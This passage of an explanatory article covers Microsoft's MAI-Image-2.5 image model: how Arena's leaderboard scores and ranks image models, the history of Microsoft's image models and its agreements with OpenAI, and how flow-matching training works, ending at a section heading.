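# MAI-Image-2.5: Microsoft's image model and its third place on the Arena leaderboard

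## Text-to-image models and the Arena ranking

MAI-Image-2.5 is an AI model that generates images from written descriptions. Microsoft AI, the division of Microsoft that builds the company's own models, announced it on 26 May 2026. According to the announcement, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026), the model ranked third on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Arena (formerly LMArena) is a public website where people choose between the outputs of two AI models without knowing which model made which.

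The Arena ranking was the only measurement of quality in Microsoft AI's post, which also gave no price. That day, Arena was the only place where the public could try the model. Microsoft AI promised to release it within two weeks on the MAI Playground, its public test site, and on Microsoft Foundry, the cloud service through which developers use AI models. Image quality is hard to measure by other means because a program can't check a perfume advertisement against a correct answer, as it can a sum. The usual test is to ask many people which of two pictures they like better.

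### Making a picture and changing one

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Prompts run from a few words to a full page of camera settings. Microsoft AI's post on the previous model, *Introducing MAI Image 2*, includes a prompt for "a glacier wall towering like a cathedral interior" with a tiny human figure at its base for scale. MAI-Image-2.5 starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in steps, which it learned to do through a training method called flow matching.

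In image editing, the user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the model returns a changed version. Besides failing to follow the instruction, the model can fail by changing things the instruction didn't mention. *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, Microsoft AI's post for the developer release of 2 June, gives replacing an object, updating text and removing motion blur as typical edits. Arena ranks editing separately from text-to-image generation, and since January 2026 it has kept one board for edits to a single picture and another for edits that draw on several. MAI-Image-2.5 therefore has more than one Arena rank, and its rank on one board is not evidence of its rank on another.

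The history of MAI-Image-2.5 mainly involves models from three companies, and some of these models have more than one name. Google's have both an official name and a nickname, such as Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, appears as "Image-2" in The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks*. The dates below come mostly from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a dated log of additions and changes of method.

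| Maker | Usual name | Other name | Joined Arena's text-to-image board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-1 | MAI-1-Image | 13 October 2025 |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2 | | 19 March 2026 |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.5 | | 26 May 2026, as a preview |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.6 | | 10 August 2026, as a preview |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.7 | | by 29 November 2026 |
| Google | Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26 August 2025 |
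| Google | Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 21 November 2025 |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-1.5 | | 16 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | Image-2 | 21 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.5 | Sunburst and Flare versions | 8 September 2026 |

Microsoft also offers variants with "Efficient", "Flash" or "Pro" in the name. These are different models with scores of their own.

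### From one vote to a score

Arena calls each comparison between models a battle. According to its *How It Works*, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better result before the models' names appear. The note under one of Microsoft AI's charts of Arena results also mentions ties and pairs in which the voter rated both pictures poor. Arena's *FAQ* says the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the site's side-by-side mode, where users pick the two models themselves.

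Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026 and published as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and allow new or leading models to appear more often than the rest. This makes a plain winning percentage misleading, because a model that often faces the leader will lose more often than an equally good one with easier opponents.

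To get round this, Arena fits a statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, to all the votes together. It gives each competitor a single positive number for its strength, and the chance that voters prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The Arena score is that strength on a logarithmic scale like the Elo scale in chess, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. Written in scores, the rule becomes:

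P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

If A leads B by 72 points, the exponent is −72/400, or −0.18, and 10 to the power −0.18 is about 0.66. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.66, or 1.66, gives 0.60, so voters should prefer A in about 60% of battles, excluding ties. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 130 points gives 68%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

A model with a lead that looks large on the leaderboard can still lose many battles. With a 72-point lead, it loses about two in five. The score also doesn't measure how strongly voters preferred one image to the other. A vote for a slightly nicer picture counts the same as a vote against one with an obvious error, such as a person with three hands.

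Arena's program uses the formula to look for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues that presents the original system for text models, describes the scores as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts wins. The program calculates every model's score at once, so the order of the votes makes no difference, unlike in chess, where ratings change game by game. It also gives less weight to very common kinds of battle, so that the most frequently selected models don't dominate the result.

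Arena excludes some votes before this stage. In February 2026 it began using a language model to screen out prompts unsuited to the test, such as requests for a video or for a résumé in plain text. Arena reported that this removed about 15% of text-to-image prompts. Other filters remove repeated votes, conversations where the user tried to get a model to reveal its name, and votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

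A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it. It must also be open to the public, but a developer may release a model early on Arena if it publicly commits to general access within two weeks and confirms in writing that the final model will be identical. Arena marks the score of such a model as preliminary. The launch of MAI-Image-2.5 fits this exception closely. Microsoft AI promised the Playground and Foundry "within the next two weeks", and Arena removes a model that misses the deadline until it can test the public version.

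Developers may also test several variants of an unreleased model at once on Arena under code names and see the results privately. Critics have objected to this practice.

### Margins of error and ranks

Every score comes with a margin, such as ±7, that gives its confidence interval. LMArena's open-source ranking code, announced in *Arena-Rank*, computes these intervals at the 95% level. If the whole vote were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce. More votes make the interval narrower. In the table that Arena (2026) published on 3 June, a model from Reve had 3,455 votes and a margin of 11 points, Microsoft's best model had 10,132 votes and a margin of 7, and a Google model had 74,709 votes and a margin of 4.

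The interval accounts only for random sampling error in the votes. If Arena's users have different tastes from, say, the art directors Microsoft hoped to win over, collecting more votes will not reveal the difference.

When two models' intervals overlap, their order is uncertain, so Arena gives both a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is a model's position when the scores are sorted, with no ties allowed. The rank spread is the range of places the model could plausibly hold. Arena defines the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above the model's lower bound.

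The top rows of the 3 June table are a convenient example to work through. The last column gives the spread listed by Arena, and the intervals can be calculated from the scores and margins.

| Raw rank | Maker | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 1384 ± 6 | 1378–1390 | 1–1 |
| 2 | Reve | 1280 ± 11 | 1269–1291 | 2–3 |
| 3 | Google | 1269 ± 4 | 1265–1273 | 2–3 |
| 4 | Microsoft | 1254 ± 7 | 1247–1261 | 4–5 |
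| 5 | Google | 1245 ± 4 | 1241–1249 | 4–6 |
| 6 | OpenAI | 1242 ± 4 | 1238–1246 | 5–6 |

Microsoft's model had dropped one place because Reve's had just entered. Its interval runs from 1247 to 1261. Three models have intervals entirely above that range, so its best possible rank is fourth. Google's second entry, with an upper end of 1249, is the only other model that reaches above 1247, so the worst possible rank for Microsoft's model is fifth. OpenAI's second model has an upper end of 1246, one point below Microsoft's interval. Under Arena's definition, Microsoft's model and Google's second entry are tied because their intervals overlap, even though their raw ranks differ.

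Arena's rule for ties is cautious. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For margins of 7 and 4, that is about 8 points, and the gap between Microsoft's model and Google's second model is 9. A direct test of that pair might narrowly show a real difference where Arena declares a tie. Either way, the gap matters little in practice, because under the rating formula a 9-point lead means winning 51% of the votes.

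### Categories

One number per model assumes that a model is equally strong at everything, which is plainly untrue of image models. Since February 2026 Arena has therefore published separate text-to-image rankings for seven kinds of prompt:

- product, branding and commercial design
- 3D imaging and modeling
- cartoon, anime and fantasy
- photorealistic and cinematic imagery
- art
- portraits
- text rendering, meaning prompts that ask for legible words in the picture

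The categories came from an analysis of more than four million prompts. Photorealistic and cinematic prompts make up roughly 43% of the total, and 3D work about 10%. The categories overlap. A prompt for a cereal box can count as both commercial design and text rendering, so a model that spells well may rise in both rankings because of that one ability. Each category's ranking is calculated the same way as the overall one, but from fewer votes.

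A model's rank can vary a lot between categories. In Arena's data for 28 January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall and sixth for portraits. GPT-Image-1.5 generally led, but Nano Banana Pro did better in 3D imaging. For someone who only wants posters, the overall rank includes many votes on other kinds of images.

### Ranking models and ranking laboratories

Arena ranks models, so one company can hold several places in its table. Companies sometimes rank laboratories instead, each by its best model. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had an OpenAI model first, Google models second and third, and a Black Forest Labs model fourth. Black Forest Labs could truthfully have called itself the third-ranked laboratory, although its best model ranked fourth.

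Microsoft has described its rank both by model family and by individual model. In March 2026, Microsoft AI called MAI-Image-2 the "#3 model family" and placed itself among the top three text-to-image laboratories. *MAI-Image-2*, a Microsoft product page for developers, lists the model itself as debuting at number three, which is a stronger claim. The May announcement also referred to the individual model. In the 3 June table, the distinction doesn't affect Microsoft's rank because the three models above its own came from three different companies.

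### Why scores from different dates do not match

Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave each predicted vote unchanged. A score also depends on the opponents and votes included in the calculation, and Arena keeps adding both. The text-to-image board grew from 37 models and 3.8 million votes in December 2025 to 66 models and 5.4 million votes in early June 2026.

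GPT-Image-1.5's score seems to have drifted in this way. OpenAI's top model scored 1264 on 16 December 2025, the day GPT-Image-1.5 joined the leaderboard. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI's second-highest model, almost certainly the same one, scored 1242. The lower score doesn't show that its pictures got worse.

Early scores change faster because they are based on fewer votes. In the two days before Arena (2026) published its 5 June table, the score of Reve's new model fell from 1280 to 1273 as its vote count rose from 3,455 to 4,759. The score of Microsoft's model changed by one point over the same period.

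Arena has also changed its methods. In July 2025 it began reweighting battles and adopted a new way of computing intervals. The prompt filter of February 2026 raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so a 70-point gap from before the filter is not quite comparable to one from after it.

Arena made another change on 12 May 2026, two weeks before the launch of MAI-Image-2.5. It started counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into battles, and it planned to add older votes of this kind over the following month. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. It had found that voters in these sessions favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but did not mention a correction for images. On 26 October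 it began counting image battles from its agent mode, where models carry out longer tasks.

It is safest to compare models' scores within the same table. The difference between MAI-Image-2.5's score in May and a successor's score in August would reflect both the improvement in the model and any changes in the scale between those dates.

### Arena and Artificial Analysis

Another company, Artificial Analysis, runs a similarly named leaderboard for image models, the "Text to Image Arena", which it launched in 2024. *Image Generators in the Arena*, a news article from that time, described it as a counterpart to the text leaderboard that later became Arena. Both companies collect blind votes on pairs of outputs, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and report the scores on an Elo scale.

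Arena and Artificial Analysis collect votes from different people on different prompts. Arena's users write their own prompts, so its ranking reflects what they happen to want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses a curated set of English prompts, renewed every month and spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and game design, and nine abilities, such as lighting and human anatomy. Its current judges are a private pool of screened evaluators, who see short hints about what to look for and must spend a minimum time on each picture before voting.

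The zero points differ as well. Artificial Analysis fixes its scale by giving FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs exactly 1,000 points. Artificial Analysis scores from different dates aren't directly comparable either. GPT-Image-2 had 1339 points around June 2026 and 1171 by about September. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2 also dropped by well over 100 points, so the scale itself had shifted.

MAI-Image-2.5 ranked tenth in that later table, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1103 points, 68 behind GPT-Image-2. On Arena in early June, the gap between Microsoft's best model and OpenAI's was 130 points. Even these gaps are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis tested GPT-Image-2 at "high" quality and Arena listed it at "medium".

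Microsoft has cited both rankings, sometimes in nearly the same words. The title of Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) refers to Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Eleven weeks later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called MAI-Image the second-best image editing model in the world. According to 凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026), a Chinese news report, that second place came from Artificial Analysis's image editing leaderboard, and the ranked model could not yet generate images from text alone.

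## October 2025 to April 2026: Microsoft starts making its own image models

Until late 2025, Microsoft's products usually generated images with OpenAI's models. In early 2025, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and its search engine, Bing, relied on them almost entirely, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). Microsoft Designer, a graphic design app, used them too. In November 2025, two of the three models offered in Bing Image Creator were still OpenAI's: DALL-E 3, an image model from 2023, and GPT-4o, a general model that can also generate images.

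Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. A contract gave it the right to use OpenAI's technology but limited what Microsoft could build for itself.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft (2025) described the main terms on 21 January 2025. Under a contract running through 2030, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property in products such as Copilot. OpenAI's API, which outside software uses to call its models, ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each company paid the other a share of certain revenue.

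Microsoft's statement didn't mention any restrictions on its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to any later models.

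Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A computing limit remains only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI is declared. OpenAI described that limit as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

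Microsoft AI announced its first image model on 13 October, two weeks before the new agreement, and had announced a voice model and a text model in August. The old contract evidently allowed models of this kind. The October agreement gave Microsoft much more freedom over how large and general its models could be.

In February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with Amazon that Windows Central put at $50 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI responded with a joint statement that the October terms, under which Microsoft kept an exclusive license to OpenAI's models, still applied. An amended agreement ended that exclusivity later in 2026. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total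 cap.

None of these versions required Microsoft to stop using OpenAI's image models, and it could have kept them in Bing and Copilot until 2032 without training its own. In November 2025, Suleyman gave one reason for training them anyway when he told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working toward "self-sufficiency" for about a year. Microsoft's executives raised another reason, cost, the following March.

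### MAI-Image-1

MAI-Image-1 was Microsoft's first image generator "developed entirely in-house", according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). At first the public could try it only on Arena, as The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its first in-house image generation model, MAI-Image-1* noted. The model entered the text-to-image leaderboard in ninth place with 1,096 points.

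The models ranked above MAI-Image-1 included the Chinese model Hunyuan Image 3.0 in first place, Google's Nano Banana in second with 1,154 points, and OpenAI's model in seventh with 1,123 (TechBriefly, 2025). Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) later described MAI-Image-1's debut as far behind other laboratories. The gap in votes was smaller than the rank suggests. Under Arena's rating formula, voters would choose MAI-Image-1 over Nano Banana about 42% of the time and over OpenAI's model about 46% of the time. Microsoft's first attempt was fairly close to OpenAI, whose models Microsoft's products were using.

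Microsoft AI wanted the model to avoid repetitive pictures and a generic style. It said it had selected the training data rigorously and tested the model on tasks resembling real creative work, with advice from professionals in the creative industries. It claimed that the model was particularly good at landscapes and realistic lighting, such as reflections and bounced light, and that it combined speed and quality better than many larger, slower models. Readers couldn't check the claim about speed because the announcement didn't include timings or the model's size. The Arena votes support the claim about quality only in a general way, since eight models did better.

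On 4 November, Microsoft AI added MAI-Image-1 to Bing Image Creator, where users could choose between it and the two OpenAI models. It also used the model to illustrate stories in Copilot Audio Expressions, a feature that reads text aloud. Both were consumer products, and Microsoft AI did not announce access for outside developers. The model was also weak at producing legible text inside pictures, its lowest-scoring category in figures that Microsoft AI published the following spring.

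### The superintelligence team

Two days after MAI-Image-1 reached Bing, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which would make the model's successor. Suleyman had joined Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, an AI startup he founded. Karén Simonyan, who came from Inflection in the same deal, became the team's chief scientist. Other members came from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

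Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed a more limited goal. What he called humanist superintelligence would consist of very advanced systems that remain under human control and mostly specialize in particular problems. His examples were AI companions, medical diagnosis and clean energy. He didn't mention image generation, so the team's image models are only loosely connected to its stated mission. In practice, the team built advanced models of all kinds for Microsoft, and image models were among the first it released.

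Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the effort had required large investments in AI chips, though he wouldn't say how many the team had. He also expected Microsoft to need several years before it was fully working at the frontier of AI research.

Microsoft changed Suleyman's job on 17 March 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026), the company merged the teams behind its consumer and business versions of Copilot and put Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft AI executive who had previously worked at Snap, in charge of both. Suleyman could then concentrate on new models. Reuters presented the change partly as an attempt to improve Copilot and get more people to use it, while Fortune saw it as a sign that Microsoft was becoming more serious about its own models.

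The internal messages support both readings. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the change to staff. He wanted models that would help products directly, and he listed "COGS reduction" among the aims. COGS, or cost of goods sold, is what a company spends to deliver its product. For an image generator, much of that is the cost of running expensive chips to make each picture. Suleyman wrote in the same announcement that Microsoft's own models would bring the savings needed to run AI at the scale the company expected.

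After the reorganization, Suleyman was responsible for the image models but no longer ran Copilot, one of the main products that would use them. He sat on a new Copilot leadership team with Andreou, so the leaders of the model and product work still met regularly.

Two days later, Microsoft AI released MAI-Image-2. The Next Web pointed out that it was the first public model since the reorganization. However, the model can't have been a result of the reorganization, because its training had run from January to March.

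### MAI-Image-2

For the second model, Microsoft AI asked photographers, designers and other visual professionals where image generators fell short. It chose to focus on photorealism, especially natural light and accurate skin tones, so that users would spend less time retouching. It also wanted the model to produce reliable lettering for posters, diagrams and slides, and to handle crowded or surreal scenes with a lot of detail.

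Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) gives technical details that Microsoft did not provide when it launched MAI-Image-1. MAI-Image-2 has between 10 billion and 50 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), a range too wide to be much use for comparing it with other models. It accepts prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, far more than anyone is likely to need to describe a picture.

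The card also contains the best evidence that MAI-Image-2 improved on MAI-Image-1. Human raters compared pictures from different models, judging how well they matched the request and how attractive they were. MAI-Image-2 scored 1190 ± 8 and MAI-Image-1 scored 1093 ± 4. The 97-point gap means voters should prefer the newer model about 64% of the time. The largest gain, 117 points, was in rendering text. Microsoft AI didn't name the source of the ratings, but the card's seven categories match Arena's exactly, so the votes probably came from Arena.

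Microsoft AI announced third place for MAI-Image-2 in a ranking of model families, but Neowin and The Next Web both treated it as the model's own rank, behind one Google model and one OpenAI model.

A later comment from Arena makes third place very unlikely. In a May post, copied by the Chinese site TraeAI, Arena wrote that only Google DeepMind and OpenAI had previously held the top five places. One of those five models was GPT-Image-2, which arrived in April. Arena recorded no other new text-to-image model from either company between the debut of MAI-Image-2 and that post, so the other four must already have been on the leaderboard in March. Unless one of them later overtook MAI-Image-2, Microsoft's model entered in fifth place at best. It was the best model from the third-best laboratory, still a large step up from ninth place five months earlier.

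Anyone in a country where the MAI Playground was open could try MAI-Image-2 on the first day, and Microsoft AI began adding it to Copilot and Bing Image Creator. Selected business customers could also use it through an API. Microsoft AI cited one of them, the advertising group WPP, as an example of a company that needs many images. It promised other developers access through Microsoft Foundry "soon" but gave no date. By 13 April it was running its own speed tests of the model through Foundry.

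The model's main limitation was that it accepted only text, so it couldn't edit images. This mattered for the professional work Microsoft AI had in mind, because designers often start from an existing picture. It could make images of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels, about one megapixel, which is enough for a web page but small for a printed poster.

Before release, Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tried to make the model produce harmful pictures. It tested eight categories of harm, with methods ranging from plain requests to advanced attacks. The developers fixed what the team found, and the team then attacked the updated model. Microsoft AI reported, without publishing counts, that the number of problems fell significantly and that most of those remaining took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

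### MAI-Image-2-Efficient

On 14 April 2026, less than four weeks after releasing MAI-Image-2, Microsoft AI released a cheaper version. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) recommends the new model for large volumes of routine work, such as product photographs, marketing pictures and mock-ups of app screens. The model can write short text, such as headlines and labels. Microsoft AI still recommends MAI-Image-2 for portraits, anime, longer text and anything that needs the highest quality.

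The new model cost $5 per million tokens of text input and $19.50 per million tokens of image output. Microsoft AI described this as nearly 41% less than MAI-Image-2, which implies an output price of about $33 for the older model. Microsoft AI didn't state how many tokens a picture uses, so these figures don't give a price per picture.

Microsoft AI also described the new model as 22% faster and four times as efficient. Speed is how long one user waits for a picture, while efficiency is how many pictures one chip can produce in a given time. Working on several requests together raises a chip's total output but can make each user wait longer. To compare the models fairly, Microsoft AI set the same target waiting time for both, chose the best number of simultaneous requests for each, and measured the output per chip. It used Nvidia H100 chips and pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and warned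 that results would vary under other conditions.

If chip time were the only cost, a fourfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost of each picture by 75%. Microsoft lowered the price by 41%. It has other costs, and customers' requests won't always match the test conditions, but it seems to have kept part of the saving. That fits Nadella's aim of reducing the cost of delivering Microsoft's products.

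The comparison with other companies is weaker. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2-Efficient was 40% faster on average than other leading models, based on the median time to produce a complete picture. It tested Google's models through Google's own service, but ran its own two models and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 through Foundry, so differences between the services could have affected the times. Microsoft AI also used the "high" setting for GPT-Image-1.5 and a high level of reasoning for one of the Google entries. Such settings usually improve quality but take longer, so a customer who chose faster ones might have found a smaller gap. The average also doesn't show how close the fastest competitor came.

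Microsoft AI published almost nothing about the quality of the faster model's pictures, though the title of its announcement promised "Flagship Quality". Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026) has no quality scores for the new model and refers readers to the results for MAI-Image-2. The two models have the same limits on input and picture size, so the cheaper one couldn't edit images either. Microsoft AI didn't explain how it had made the model more efficient. The only outside opinion in the announcement came from Vanessa Salvo, a product manager at the stock photo company Shutterstock, which was testing the model. She reported "strong progress" and thought the model was "trending in the right direction".

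MAI-Image-2-Efficient was much more widely available than the previous models. Any developer could use it on Foundry from the first day. The announcement advertised "no preview", but the model card listed the Foundry release as a public preview, which falls under separate Microsoft terms. Microsoft AI also began adding the model to Copilot and Bing and planned to bring it to PowerPoint, but users in the European Union had to wait.

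### Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2

Google's Nano Banana 2 joined Arena's leaderboard three weeks before MAI-Image-2, and it could do several things that Microsoft's models couldn't. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it accepted images as well as text and could produce images of up to 4096 by 4096 pixels, sixteen times as many as MAI-Image-2. It offered 14 aspect ratios and took four to six seconds per image. It could also search the web for information or reference images before generating a picture, and keep up to five characters consistent across a series of images. It ranked first on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard at the time of the article.

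The competition for first place was close until April. According to *Arena Trends* (2026), a post by Arena on X, Google and OpenAI had traded the lead by small margins since January, while everyone else remained below 1,200 points. MAI-Image-2, with 1,190, was therefore near the top of the group behind them. Nano Banana 2 had about 1,270 points at the time of the post, so voters would be expected to prefer it to MAI-Image-2 about 61% of the time.

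OpenAI then released GPT-Image-2, which entered the leaderboard on 21 April with 1,512 points. Arena said its 242-point lead over Nano Banana 2 was the largest it had seen in text-to-image. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of votes between the two models. GPT-Image-2 also took first place on both of Arena's image editing leaderboards, where Microsoft didn't yet have a model.

The lead later shrank. On 5 May, Arena updated GPT-Image-2's score to reflect votes from its full user base, which implies that the first score came from a narrower group. By 3 June the model was 115 points ahead of Google's best, still a clear lead, and would have been expected to win about 66% of votes against it.

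Microsoft could not reach first place in the spring of 2026 on either set of figures, but the places just below it were within reach. The older Google and OpenAI models scored within about 80 points of MAI-Image-2, and Microsoft had gained more than that between its first and second models.

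## April and May 2026: how MAI-Image-2.5 was built and trained

Microsoft began training MAI-Image-2.5 on 17 April 2026, three days after it released MAI-Image-2-Efficient and four days before GPT-Image-2 appeared on Arena. A preview of the model was on Arena's leaderboard 39 days after training began. The start date comes from Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), which accompanied the developer release of 2 June. The card is short and leaves out most of what an engineer would need to build a similar model.

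### Size, dates and design

MAI-Image-2.5 is a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the tables that convert pieces of text into lists of numbers. Microsoft AI gave only a wide range for MAI-Image-2's parameter count, so the new model could be larger, smaller or the same size. Prompts can still be up to 32,000 tokens long.

MAI-Image-2.5 can generate images of up to 1,048,576 pixels, or 1024 by 1024. The limit applies to the total, so one side can be longer than 1024 pixels if the other is short enough. For example, a banner of 1536 by 640 pixels would fit.

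Microsoft gives the training dates as "April 17, 2026 – Ongoing", although developers could already use the model. Microsoft most likely released a snapshot and kept training. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the same number of parameters and the same start date for the successor, with training ending on 22 July, so one training run probably produced both models, though Microsoft hasn't confirmed this. The snapshot would have stayed fixed, since Arena requires the public version of a model to be identical to the preview.

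According to the card, Microsoft rebuilt MAI-Image-2.5 "from the ground up" for editing. The model now accepts pictures as well as text, but it is less clear whether Microsoft discarded the older model's parameters and started again. Microsoft entered "N/A" in the card's field for other models that this one depends on. In the later card, it used the same field to record that MAI-Image-2.6-Flash came from MAI-Image-2.6, so the "N/A" suggests that MAI-Image-2.5 was trained from scratch. But the later card repeats the sentence about a rebuild for MAI-Image-2.6, which apparently came from the same run as MAI-Image-2.5, so the phrase may be partly stock wording.

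Microsoft doesn't name the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use. It also doesn't disclose the network's internal layout, how much computing power the training took, or how many steps the model needs to make a picture. The example requests for new pictures in Microsoft's programming guide, *MAI Image 2.5 (Private Preview)* (2026), contain only the model's name, the prompt, a width and a height, so developers apparently can't adjust the number of steps.

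Microsoft disclosed much more about its new text model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages, gives that model's number of layers and the number of Nvidia GB200 chips used to train it, roughly 8,000. The best guide to what Microsoft left out about its image model is Qwen-Image, an open competitor from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025). Its image network also has 20 billion parameters, and its text encoder is a separate model with another 7 billion. Microsoft doesn't specify whether its own 20 billion includes the encoder, so even the one precise figure it gives is hard to compare.

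### Flow matching

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture. Flow matching trains the model's neural network to predict the direction of a path from the noise to the picture. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented the method in the form that image models now commonly use.

The standard path is a straight line. Training takes a real image, generates noise of the same size, and mixes them:

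x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

The mixture x_t is pure noise at t = 0, half noise and half image at t = 0.5, and the image at t = 1. As t increases, the mixture changes at a constant rate, equal to the image minus the noise. The network takes x_t and t as input and predicts this difference. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared gap between the predicted and true differences, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of t.

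Suppose brightness runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a pixel is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the real image. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4), or 1.2. A quarter of the way from the noise to the image, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.1. If the network receives −0.1 and predicts a direction of 1.0, the squared error is (1.2 − 1.0)², or 0.04.

To generate a picture, the model starts with fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. If each step is 0.25 and the network correctly predicts 1.2 each time, the pixel rises by 0.3 per step, from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.8.

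In this example, one big step would have worked just as well. Real generation is harder because no target image exists, and the same noise could lead to many different pictures. Paths to different training images can pass through the same point, where the network can't distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the network's best prediction is therefore the average direction of the paths through that point.

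Suppose that half the training images have a bright pixel of 0.8 and half have a dark one of −0.8. From noise of −0.4, the two directions are 1.2 and −0.4, with an average of 0.4. One full step would end at 0, a gray that appears in none of the images. Smaller steps let the network revise its prediction as the noise fades. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a perfect network would take this route:

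| t | Pixel value | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.30 | +0.29 |
| 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −2.14 |
| 1 | −0.79 | |

The pixel drifts near the middle at first because both outcomes are still plausible. By t = 0.75, the bright outcome is very unlikely. A pixel at −0.25 on its way to 0.8 would have had to start from a noise value of −3.4, which a bell curve produces less than once in a thousand draws. The network therefore predicts the dark pixel, and the last step ends within about 0.01 of it. A different starting value would have led to the bright pixel, so the same prompt can produce different pictures.

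As the table shows, straight training paths don't guarantee a straight route during generation. Lipman and colleagues said the same of their method, though they expected the averaged directions to stay fairly simple. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, straight paths made training and generation faster than the curved paths of earlier diffusion models did.

Their method also works with those curved paths. Microsoft says it used flow matching but doesn't say which path it chose, so MAI-Image-2.5 may or may not use the straight line in the formula. The number of steps matters more to customers, because each step requires another run of the network. All else being equal, a model that takes 40 steps needs about ten times as much computation per picture as one that takes four.

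### How the prompt steers the picture

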